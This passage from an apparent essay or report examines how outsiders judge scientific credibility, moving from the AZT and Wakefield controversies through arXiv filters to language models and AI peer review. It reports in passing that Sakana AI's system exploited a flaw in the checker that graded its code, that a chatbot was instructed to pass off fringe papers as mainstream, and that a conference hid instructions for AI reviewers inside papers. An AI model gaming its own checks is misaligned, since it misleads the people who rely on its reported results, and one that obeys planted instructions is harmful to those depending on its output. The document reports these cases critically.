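The case against AZT meets the first criterion, unlike a book chapter that the South African health minister circulated in 2000, which blamed HIV on a plot by the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA. Weinel judges that Mbeki fails the second, because he had no relevant training and only brief contact with specialists. Whether the case meets the third is debatable, because the Papadopulos-Eleopulos review discussed other people's experiments but contained no new ones. The AZT controversy clearly fails the fourth, because one paper opposed hundreds of papers and the regulators.

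The second criterion is an odd one to rely on here. Mbeki was passing on other people's claims. If Duesberg had addressed parliament in his place, the originator would have been a distinguished scientist, but the evidence about AZT would have been the same. Weinel answers that Mbeki created the controversy and did not merely report it. That may be a fair criticism of Mbeki, but it is irrelevant to whether experts disagreed. In the thesis, Weinel also applies the fourth criterion to AZT, and it gives a much better reason for dismissing the controversy.

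The fourth criterion can also be the hardest for an outsider to apply. Weinel's example of a controversy that fails it is Weber's attempt in the early 1990s to persuade members of Congress not to fund LIGO. Weber could point to his own published calculations, which implied that his cheap bars were sensitive enough. Physicists had rejected those calculations aloud at conferences in the 1980s, so a congressman searching the journals would not have found the argument.

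In the AZT case, an outsider could have learned what specialists thought by reading, as long as she did not start with the dissenters' websites. Weinel interviewed South African scientists, but most of his evidence for a consensus comes from trial reports, database searches and licensing decisions, all of which were available to Mbeki's staff. Drug regulators have to reach a verdict, which nobody has to do for gravitational waves.

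### How many lives

Collins and colleagues repeat a figure of 10,000 avoidable deaths, introducing it with "it has been said" and citing no source. The published estimates are higher, and they don't all count the same thing.

Weinel's 2009 article cites an epidemiological study by Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), which estimated that the delay led to about 35,000 avoidable HIV infections in babies between 2000 and 2005. Harvard's announcement of the same study put the lives lost to South African AIDS policy at 330,000, but most of those were people who went without treatment for their own infections. Weinel's own rough figure, from 2008, is 105,000 infected babies over three years. He assumed that 70,000 babies a year caught the virus and that a national programme would have halved that number, which supposes that it would have reached every mother at once. South Africa actually reached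 about 15 per cent of the women who needed the drugs in 2004 and 57 per cent in 2007.

The 10,000 might be so low because it covers a shorter period. The government used the safety argument against AZT for about ten months, until August 2000, when it chose to test another drug, nevirapine. On Weinel's assumptions, AZT would have prevented roughly 29,000 infections in ten months if every mother had received it, and about 4,400 at the coverage of 2004. The 10,000 falls within that range, but Collins and colleagues don't say how anyone arrived at it. The difference between infections and deaths does not explain the low figure, because very few untreated children survived for more than a few years.

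All of these numbers also assume that South Africa would have provided the drugs if its leaders had understood the science.

### Ignorance or politics

The government had refused to pay for AZT a year before Mbeki said anything about its safety, and it kept saying that a national programme was unaffordable. Weinel counts almost 22 months of delay up to August 2000. He blames only six of them, starting in February 2000 when the medicines regulator delivered its final report on AZT, directly on the misrepresentation of expert advice. He concludes that the basic problem was political, because Mbeki and a few people around him could impose their choice on the country. If cost alone would have kept AZT out of the clinics, the misreading may have caused far fewer deaths than people usually attribute to it.

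There is also good evidence that Mbeki knew what specialists thought. One scientist told Weinel that Mbeki asked a group of South African researchers about the Duesberg papers in about August 1999, and that the contact soon ended because the researchers were critical. Mbeki also sought support from Malegapuru Makgoba, an immunologist who headed the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC) and was, according to the SAMRC, a political comrade. Makgoba read some 1,500 pages that Mbeki sent him and called them "pure rubbish". When Cherry and his colleagues reported serious flaws in the Papadopulos-Eleopulos review, the reply came from Papadopulos-Eleopulos and colleagues. The regulator's interim report, in November, found that the benefits of AZT in pregnancy far outweighed the known risks, but the government never published the final report.

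Mbeki seems to have believed what he said about safety. He hardly needed it as a pretext, because cost was already the official reason, and no scientist could refute a decision to spend the money on something else. He also sent his sources to his critics and offered to admit publicly that he was wrong if anyone proved it. He described working through papers with dictionaries around him and telephoning the health minister to ask what words meant.

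He did not accept the specialists' right to settle the question. He compared the exclusion of the dissenters to the suppression of dissent under apartheid, and when he appointed an advisory panel on AIDS in 2000, about 16 of its 33 members were dissenters. Someone who sees a scientific consensus as censorship will not be reassured that nearly every scientist shares it.

Lack of immersion therefore explains the October 1999 speech well, or at least explains how a pile of papers by people with impressive titles could look like a dispute. It explains the following months less well. Collins could reply that a few letters and meetings are not immersion, and that Mbeki might have come to trust the specialists if he had spent long enough among them, as the Glasgow physicists came to trust their Russian visitor. American patient activists did master AIDS research partly by talking to the researchers.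 But the explanation becomes untestable if every rejection of expert advice is attributed to a lack of immersion.

Collins does not object to a government overruling scientists for political reasons. But if Mbeki was worried about cost, or about depending on Western drug companies, Collins thinks he should have said so, because a political decision presented as a scientific one is hard to debate.

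### Wakefield's paper and two kinds of error

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight said their child's behaviour had changed within two weeks of the MMR vaccine, a combined injection against measles, mumps and rubella. At a press conference, Wakefield suggested that the vaccine might cause autism and that three separate injections would be safer. Parts of the British press took this seriously, and vaccination rates fell.

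Wakefield's paper stated, "We did not prove an association". It had only twelve cases and relied on parents' memories of when the symptoms began. More than 500,000 British children received the vaccine each year, so some were bound to show signs of autism soon afterwards by coincidence. Weinel accepts that Wakefield had relevant expertise, but he judges that the controversy fails the third criterion because no research supported the claim that the vaccine caused autism.

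Collins and colleagues think even casual scrutiny would have exposed the weakness, although most journalists missed it. That judgment is a little harsh, because the paper did raise the vaccine as a possible "environmental trigger" and its lead author was telling journalists to worry. Still, they could have found the disclaimer without knowing any gastroenterologists. Citation counts would not have helped them. Google Scholar listed 2,142 citations by August 2015, more than thirty of them from that year, even though *The Lancet* had already retracted the paper.

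Readers who believed Wakefield's paper had shown that the vaccine causes autism made a reading error, which they could have corrected by checking the text. Taking the Papadopulos-Eleopulos review as a sign that AIDS specialists were divided was a credibility error. The review did argue that AZT was toxic and useless, but a reader could understand all of it and still not know that almost nobody in the field agreed.

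Two questions, asked in order, usually separate them:

1. Where does the paper say what the reader thinks it says? If it doesn't say it, or says the opposite, the reader has made a reading error.
2. If the paper does say it, what does the reader believe about specialists' opinion of it? If that belief is wrong, and a careful stranger with only the paper in front of her could not have known, it is a credibility error.

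One person can make both mistakes. Mbeki's use of the mitochondria paper fails the first question, and his use of the review fails the second. The test also doesn't identify the remedy, since Cherry found much of what was wrong with the review by searching a database.

Some mistakes are visible only to readers who know the subject. The review argued that AZT could not work in patients because it had not reached the necessary chemical form even under "ideal" laboratory conditions. David Back, a toxicologist who gave evidence for the drug's manufacturer, replied that the experiment was never designed to imitate the human body, so the conditions were not ideal for that purpose. Without learning some pharmacology, a layperson could read the review several times and miss the problem, and hearing that specialists disliked the paper would not tell her what it was.

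## Whether software can recover the missing judgement from text

Mike Cherry found much of what was wrong with the AZT review by searching a database, and a program could run that kind of search for everybody. If enough of specialists' opinions can be inferred from their writing, software might collect them and show an outsider which papers a field ignores. She would then get the benefit of immersion without spending years talking to physicists.

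### The arXiv filters

arXiv received about 100,000 papers in the year to July 2015, and fewer than six full-time staff ran it with the help of volunteer moderators. They could not read everything, so software looked first. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, describes how it worked, mainly from interviews with five moderators and with Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the server.

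After some technical checks on the files, the software examined the text twice. The first check concerned content. It set aside the few hundred commonest words and counted the technical ones, such as "superconductivity" or "black hole". It then used a method called naive Bayes to estimate how well those words fitted each subject category:

P(category | words) ∝ P(category) × P(word₁ | category) × P(word₂ | category) × …

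The method is naive because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, although "black" and "hole" go together. Ginsparg built it only to sort papers into categories, and was surprised to find that the papers it could not place were often fringe science.

The second check counted only common words, such as "the" and "of". Their frequencies follow a regular pattern in any long text, with small variations that depend on the subject and the author's native language. Ginsparg compressed the counts into a two-dimensional map, where physics papers fell in one region and computer science papers in another. Some papers fell outside every region. His explanation was that people trained in a field learn to write its language in ways that outsiders don't manage to copy.

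This result supports the idea that software can recover social knowledge from text. Nobody teaches physicists how often to write "which", but the software could use such habits to tell who had been through the training.

Collins and colleagues, including Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, report how the filters performed on 55,667 physics submissions between July 2014 and July 2015. Moderators rejected 537 of these, just under 1 per cent, and the filters had flagged 88 per cent of the rejected papers. Moderators moved another 302 into the low-status "general physics" category, and the filters had flagged 91 per cent of those. Both percentages exclude papers that the software could not process, such as those that were too short.

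The 88 per cent figure probably overstates how well the filters work. arXiv usually posted an unflagged paper without further review, so moderators had little chance to reject the bad papers that the software missed. Moderators also saw the classifier's results before they decided, and their decisions went back into its training.

The percentage also doesn't measure false alarms. If the filters flagged 5 per cent of the papers that moderators did not reject, about 2,750 of those papers would have carried a flag, compared with roughly 470 flagged papers that moderators went on to reject. A moderator can sort through the flagged papers fairly quickly, but an outsider who borrowed the software would lack the judgement to do so.

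### Four papers the filters passed

Collins and Reyes-Galindo each picked two papers that, as far as they knew, specialists did not take seriously, and Ginsparg ran them through the software. Collins picked Weber's 1996 paper and the 1989 paper on supernova 1987A. The software passed Weber's paper, although the three had worried that its age would make the style look odd. It would have sent the supernova paper for a second look, but only to decide between two respectable categories.

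Reyes-Galindo had trained as a physicist and knew the research on the Casimir effect, a tiny force between uncharged surfaces placed very close together. Physicists in that field had spent a decade arguing over which of two models of a metal surface to use when comparing theory with precise measurements. Neither side won, and younger researchers moved on to other questions. In 2015 V. M. Mostepanenko, a respected theorist, published a paper that went over the old arguments again. A specialist told the authors that insiders greet such papers with "oh no, not this again!", but added that the papers are technically correct.

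The arXiv software would have accepted the last paper, a 1978 article by Robert Beyer, as normal. Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors had cited it for their definition of acoustic radiation pressure, the steady push that sound exerts on a surface. The senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, approved the reference because the article was often cited and came from a highly ranked journal. A referee then warned them that the article dealt with "a silly polemic" from the 1970s and that citing it might restart the quarrel. They replaced the reference, and the journal accepted their paper three days later.

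The filters flagged none of the four as fringe science. The sample is tiny and the authors chose it themselves, but they could hardly have done otherwise, since a program can't list such papers for sampling if only specialists can recognise them. Two of the four are doubtful examples, because some physicists still thought highly of Mostepanenko's work, and the case against Beyer rests on one referee. The gravitational-wave papers are better evidence, but both appeared in the same journal and relied on Weber's detectors.

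The filters would have flagged the Clapham paper, which ten physicists had declined to read. Collins and colleagues attribute the flagging to subtle cues in the text but don't say which ones. One likely reason is the paper's subject, since Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that the system immediately flags articles on long-outdated topics, and attacks on relativity are a famous example. Another is that Clapham was an outsider arguing with gravitational-wave physicists, so he may well have combined words in ways that they don't.

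Weber founded the field and wrote like its other members. When they stopped believing him in the 1970s, his vocabulary presumably stayed the same. The filters can detect whether an author belongs to a community, but Weber had lost his standing within his.

### Why citation counts do not help

Citation counts can mislead, as the figures for Weber's and Wakefield's papers showed, and Beyer's article is an odder case. By 2015 it had 93 citations on Google Scholar, which had accumulated steadily since 1978. It may simply be a useful reference, but nobody could tell from the count that it had once been part of a silly argument.

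A new paper has hardly any citations to count. Mostepanenko's paper had five in the high-energy physics database, of which two were his own, one came from close collaborators and one was highly critical. The normal number also depends on the field. Collins and colleagues quote an estimate that five years after publication, about 20 per cent of papers in medicine still have no citations, compared with 40 per cent in science and engineering and 95 per cent in the humanities.

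Citation speed has the same weakness. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), which tests whether AI systems can recognise promising research, ranks papers by how quickly they accumulate citations, partly because this measure needs no experts. Citation speed may be a fair guide to which methods other researchers pick up, but it would also rank Wakefield's retracted paper highly.

A very low citation count is somewhat informative when a paper's claim would be sensational if true. In 2008 supporters of the supernova result posted a new analysis of it on arXiv. By 2015 the analysis had one citation, in a footnote to a doctoral thesis. Physicists who believed that cheap bars had detected gravitational waves would surely have cited it more often.

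### Language models and specialists' talk

A program would have to read the citing articles to identify the hostile ones. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do that. They learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue, and a large one has processed more physics than any physicist could read.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that this is still the wrong material. They picture scientific knowledge as moving from left to right, from new ideas that specialists discuss mostly in conversation within small groups to the settled knowledge of textbooks. Writing accumulates as an idea moves to the right. A language model learns from the writing and has no access to the conversations where physicists decide that a paper isn't worth reading.

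They concede that the written record might contain so little in favour of Clapham's idea, and so little respect for the journals that print such ideas, that a model would "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" without access to any spoken discussion. They answer that physicists would not accept a statistical measure in place of their own sense of what is relevant, because such a measure would rule out every radical innovation from the start.

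That answer is weaker than it looks. The physicists who declined to read Clapham's paper also knew they might be missing an unknown Einstein, and they took the risk. An outsider who wants to know what the field thinks today doesn't need a program that can spot the next Einstein, so a model that faithfully reproduced the field's prejudices would be ideal for her.

Language models also have an advantage in a case like Weber's, because a model trained on the physics literature has probably processed the old refutations and could connect them with his name when someone asks about the 1996 paper.

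Collins and Thorne's tests bear on this question only indirectly. In April 2025 they asked a panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism. All of them answered no, and most mentioned Wakefield's discredited study. Models can therefore reproduce a verdict that specialists and health agencies have put in writing many times. Collins and Thorne suspect that developers may also have corrected the answers by hand.

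Their other test used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three boxes. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept, because the first box has a one-in-three chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a two-in-three chance. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should swap. All 20 models recommended swapping. The ten human participants all considered that survivors might prefer a goat, in which case the contestant should generally keep the first box.

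The contrast is striking, but Collins and Thorne had discarded four of the 14 human replies. Two gave no reasons, and one of these was just "yes", which is what the models answered. The other two disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Collins and Thorne also expect future models to pass because their article will by then be in the training text, so a later success would not count against their theory. The puzzle tests whether someone notices that a goat is useful after an apocalypse, which is very different from knowing what physicists think of Joseph Weber.

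Collins and Thorne conclude that language models can manage the literature search for a doctorate but not the original thought. Mathematical results from 2026 have made that view out of date. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, reports that the model was already helping to solve other long-open problems. Collins and Thorne do allow computers a role in what they call hypernormal sciences, where everyone agrees on the procedures and researchers solve set puzzles. But a disproof that nobody had found in eighty years is original work by any ordinary standard, even if mathematics belongs in that category.

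The example of mathematics does not refute the separate claim about credibility. Someone with enough training, or a proof-checking program, can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or what other mathematicians think of the author. Whether gravitational-wave physicists take a paper seriously cannot be checked this way, because it is a fact about the physicists.

Giving a model Weber's 1996 paper and asking what specialists made of it would probably no longer be a fair test, because Collins has written about the paper so often that the model could repeat his account. Testers would need a paper whose bad reputation nobody has written down, and they would have to find one by asking specialists.

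Models may eventually gain access to the conversations. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argued that learning from the internet is not socialisation, but thought that models which understood speech and recognised objects might one day acquire something equivalent. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn as Collins did, though they think that, like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also think it would be dangerous to let models learn continually from speech, because expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, whereas nobody would control what the models heard.

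### A chatbot told to trust the fringe

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot the wrong papers to read. Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, physicists at Cardiff University, chose the papers from viXra, an alternative to the preprint server arXiv. They picked ten on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory can predict.

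The team uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They instructed the model to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead a user back to viXra. They didn't retrain it. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and writing the instructions took a few more.

Two experts then marked answers from the customised and ordinary versions of ChatGPT out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, the ordinary version averaged 7.9 and the customised one 1.4. Asked whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine-structure constant, the customised version answered yes and listed ten explanations, including the packing of spheres, the golden ratio and knots in spacetime. It presented these as the view found "across the literature", though they came from just the ten papers.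 The non-physicist authors admit they couldn't have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

The authors call this a demonstration, which seems right, because it shows that someone can cheaply build a chatbot that passes off fringe physics as mainstream. It does not show that the model lacks judgement. The instructions forbade comparison with other work, which any judgement would depend on, and a research assistant given the same instructions would have written much the same thing.

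The marks for ordinary ChatGPT are more informative. It mostly agreed with the experts on what the field accepts, which counts in the software's favour. But the questions were easy, such as whether gravitational waves exist, and the authors describe the answers as well-established knowledge.

In another, harder test, the team told several models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have identified so heavy a black hole. The models lacked technical facts, and the request to write a paper may have discouraged them from objecting, so the result is weak evidence about whether they know whom physicists trust.

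### Agreeing with experts about proposals

AI researchers have begun to measure something closer to specialist judgement because they hope to hand some of their own work to models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. AI safety research tries to understand and reduce the risks from AI systems, and much of it has no quick test of success.

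Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set included only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. It also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

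The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60 per cent of the time. The authors estimate that other researchers would have agreed with the researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5 was the only model distinguishable from chance, and only just.

The 77 per cent figure applies to pairs of proposals selected because someone was sure of the answer and saw a large difference. Before discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. In a comment on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the models had not been able to discuss their answers. One author conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

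Talking seemed to matter, as Collins might have expected. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59 to 68 per cent after the pairs had talked. But across all judgements it fell slightly, from 53 to 49 per cent, and the samples are small. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. The most common cause, at 23 per cent, was different expectations about how AI systems and techniques would behave. The ten researchers were fairly junior and sometimes worked outside their specialties, so they may not have had a settled collective opinion for a model to learn.

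Some of the models' failures also look fixable. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On pairs that answered the same question, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered it better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised their scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

### Predicting what an experiment will find

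Language models have done better when an experiment determines the right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had performed better. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on thousands of earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time on ideas about language processing, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts. On the full set of test pairs, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Models without this training did no better than guessing, even when they could consult the same papers.

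So a model can learn from text to beat specialists at a judgement they find hard. But the training required thousands of pairs with already published results. To train a model on reputations in the same way, someone would have to ask specialists what they thought of thousands of papers, and keep asking as opinions changed.

Judging a proposal, predicting a result and knowing a paper's reputation are different tasks, but they are easy to confuse because one experienced physicist may do all three. Weber's claim that a crystal could stop neutrinos shows the difference. Someone asked to predict the result should have said that there would be no force on the crystal. Someone asked to judge a proposal for the experiment could reasonably have recommended it, because it was cheap. Someone asked about the claim's reputation would have had to know that most physicists disbelieved it but were still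 willing to examine it, which neither of the other two answers reveals.

The newest results show that these abilities develop unevenly. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much computing models and human experts needed to reach a given score on the same AI research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human attempts. Choosing the problem seems harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

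Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, come closest to testing whether models know where a field is going. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on specific approaches and on which literature to cite. This is consistent with Collins's view that the broad outline of a field is in print while the latest thinking is still mostly shared in conversation. It could also mean that the future is hard to predict, and a proposal nobody pursued in 2026 may still have been good.

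None of these tests asks a model how seriously specialists take a particular published paper.

### Reading papers through a chatbot

Many outsiders now ask a chatbot what a paper found instead of opening it, which introduces a new source of reading errors. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". Three of the models did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

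Those models are old, and current ones may omit fewer qualifications. The mistake is still hard for an outsider to catch, because she can read the summary closely and understand every word without noticing that a qualification is missing. She could at least find the qualification by opening the paper.

Credibility errors are harder to test because only specialists can grade the answers. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested for them in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, using the physics literature on cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have studied cuprates since 1986 and still disagree about how they work. Twelve experts wrote 67 questions about this literature, and nine of them graded six AI systems' answers without knowing which system had written each one.

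Four of the systems searched the open web. The other two answered from 1,726 experimental papers, which the team had collected mostly from the references in 15 review articles that experts recommended. Google's NotebookLM, which used this collection, beat all four web-searching systems on balance, completeness and evidence.

The experts were impressed by how much the systems could do, but complained that they mixed up speculation with what the field accepts. Those with web access cited unreviewed preprints and popular articles. Systems also cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in one group of cuprates and left out the later work that had revised it, even though the collection included those papers.

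The answers date from December 2024, and some of the experts noticed that newer models handled text better. Guo and colleagues warn that the authoritative tone of the answers could mislead non-experts even where the errors were subtle. The advantage of a good collection of papers is least likely to have dated. By choosing the review articles, the experts had in effect given the software some of their domain-specific discrimination, whereas the Cardiff physicists had withheld theirs when they filled a chatbot with viXra papers.

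An outsider who uploads a folder of papers has to choose which papers to include herself. A chatbot told to rely on the pages that Mbeki sent to Makgoba could have given Mbeki a clear and confident summary of them.

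## How AI research is published and who relies on it

Much AI research is not published in journals. A result may appear first on arXiv, a company's website or a discussion forum, and it may never be published anywhere else. How far an outsider can trust a document depends partly on who checked it before it came out, and this varies widely in AI.

### What each kind of source certifies

| Source | Who checks it before it appears | What a reader can infer |
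|---|---|---|
| Preprint | arXiv's software and volunteer moderators | It resembles research and suits its subject category |
| Conference paper | Usually at least three reviewers, and a senior researcher who weighs their reports | These people found it sound and interesting enough to present |
| Laboratory post | The company's own staff | The company is willing to put its name to the claim |
| System card | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | The developer reports these test results for this model |
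| Forum post | Usually nobody | The author was willing to post it |

AI researchers treat a few annual conferences much as doctors treat leading medical journals. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious. Its reviewers don't know who wrote the papers, and they discuss the authors' replies before papers are accepted or rejected.

The organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, say that reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the finding is new and important. They call the judgement of importance entirely subjective and say that research communities are defined by their collective taste, which is close to what Collins means by domain-specific discrimination. They also say that peer review exists partly to communicate credibility to non-experts, who have to make decisions but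 cannot assess the research.

Laboratory posts and system cards often contain evidence that nobody else could have collected, because few people outside the company can test a model before its release. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to leave out. Companies also post preprints, as Apple did in 2025 with a paper on the limits of reasoning models, and arXiv's moderators don't verify results, whether they come from a company or a student.

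The premise that specialists' informal judgements seldom reach print is weaker for AI than for gravitational-wave physics, because outsiders can read more of them. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. On the forum LessWrong, objections appear below a post, as they did with *TASTE*. However, a reader has to know that these pages exist, and one set of reviews is a poor guide to what the field thinks.

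### Two committees for the same paper

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the NeurIPS programme in 2014 and tested how consistent its decisions were. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43. If a different committee had judged the submissions, about half the accepted papers would have been different.

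The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23 per cent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If the committees had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed about 35 per cent. The 23 per cent slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews as agreement. Without those papers, the committees disagreed about 27 per cent.

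Acceptance was still informative, since each committee accepted about half of the papers the other had accepted and about 15 per cent of those the other had rejected.

The honours that committees gave to their favourite papers were less informative. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. The other committee accepted 28 of those 54 choices in any form, or 52 per cent, compared with 49 per cent of ordinary acceptances. A journalist who writes that a leading conference chose a paper for a talk therefore adds very little to the fact that the conference accepted it.

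Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After they corrected for how lenient each reviewer was, the reviewers' shared judgement and private opinions accounted for almost equal amounts of the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27 in the model's units). Seven years later, they looked up how often each submission had been cited. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers that they could trace to another outlet. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

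That conclusion may be slightly unfair to the reviewers. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is hard to detect within such a narrow range. Citations also measure influence rather than soundness. Wakefield's retracted paper, for example, has been cited many times.

Both experiments took place before chatbots could write a plausible review. According to the news site Semafor, a 2025 AI conference found that 21 per cent of its peer reviews were likely AI-generated. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in the papers it sent out for review, telling any AI that read them to include certain phrases in its review. The conference caught about 2 per cent of authors breaking its ban on AI reviewing and rejected their own submissions. This method could catch only reviewers who gave an AI the whole file and didn't notice the odd phrases, so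 the true share was probably higher.

If two committees rely on the same chatbot, they may well agree more often than the committees of 2014 and 2021 did, but that would not make them better judges. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could be perfectly consistent by accepting papers according to the number of references.

### Why "not peer reviewed" says less in AI

Journalists often warn readers that a study is "not peer reviewed." The warning is useful only if it applies to bad papers much more often than to good ones. That is roughly true in medicine, where important clinical results have usually waited for a journal. In AI, the warning applies to almost everything new, because excellent and worthless papers both start out as preprints. Suh, Bang and Han (2025) note in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* that AI researchers already used preprints routinely before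 the COVID-19 pandemic, while medical researchers were hesitant about them.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek posted a preprint about R1, a model it had trained to reason through problems step by step. Other groups were trying to reproduce the results within days, and many had built on the method by the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September. It was accurate to call the paper "not peer reviewed" during those eight months, but a reader who knew only that would have missed that many researchers were already checking the work.

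The phrase also covers papers that their authors have not yet submitted, papers that a conference rejected, and papers that a company never intended to submit. Only rejection is a reason for doubt, and given the NeurIPS experiments, it is a fairly weak one.

AI publishing differs from medical publishing mostly in where good work first appears. Medical reviewers are not necessarily better judges. *The Lancet* reviewed and published Wakefield's paper, and Beygelzimer and colleagues cite studies from several fields that found reviewers often disagreed.

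### What a researcher knows that the paper omits

An AI researcher reading a new preprint usually starts with the results and asks whether the comparison is fair. Even if every number is correct, the paper may not include the information she needs to decide.

A researcher in the field knows which benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions used to compare models, are no longer useful. For years, papers reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to virology. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer marked as correct. By then the best models were scoring close to 90 per cent, so a one-point gain may mean only that a model has learned to give the wrong answers in the key.

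She also knows which baselines are weak. A baseline is the score that a new method has to beat, and the researchers proposing the method often measure it themselves. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on improving language models' reasoning through further training. Most of them gave the original model a much lower score than its developer or standard tests had reported, which made the training seem to help more than it did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. The critique was a blog post, which a person who had read only the seven papers would not have seen.

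Many models are already old when a paper about them comes out. In the 2025 cuprate study, for example, the experts graded answers from December 2024. Suh and colleagues cite an estimate that journal review can take six months to two years, which is long enough for several new generations of AI models to appear. A paper normally names the models it tested, but an outsider may not know that one of them was out of date, and may read "language models cannot do this" as a claim about current models.

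Finally, researchers remember whose results held up when checked. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics chips, and said it made some operations up to 100 times faster. Within days, users who tried the code found that some of it was slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the program that checked its work. A researcher who remembers this will probably wait for an independent test of Sakana's next such claim, and may be quicker to believe DeepSeek. Either judgment could be wrong, since a company can improve or become careless.

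All four examples are documented somewhere, but not in the papers concerned. An outsider could check a model's age in a minute, and searching for a benchmark's name and "errors" would probably reveal the problems with MMLU. The baselines are harder to check, because she would have to suspect a particular number in a table. A group's reputation is harder still, and is closest to what Collins found among gravitational-wave physicists, who knew Weber's history from memory.

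### More papers than reviewers can read

In the first nine months of 2026, arXiv received about 30 per cent more papers than in the same months of 2025. Annual growth had averaged about 10 per cent in the quarter-century before ChatGPT.

According to the organisers of ICLR, part of the pressure on conferences comes from AI systems that can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot understand or verify the claims in them. About 20 per cent of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author qualified to review. The organisers say many of these submissions were excellent, but the conference rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. For 2027, each author may appear on only one such paper and at most 20 submissions in total.

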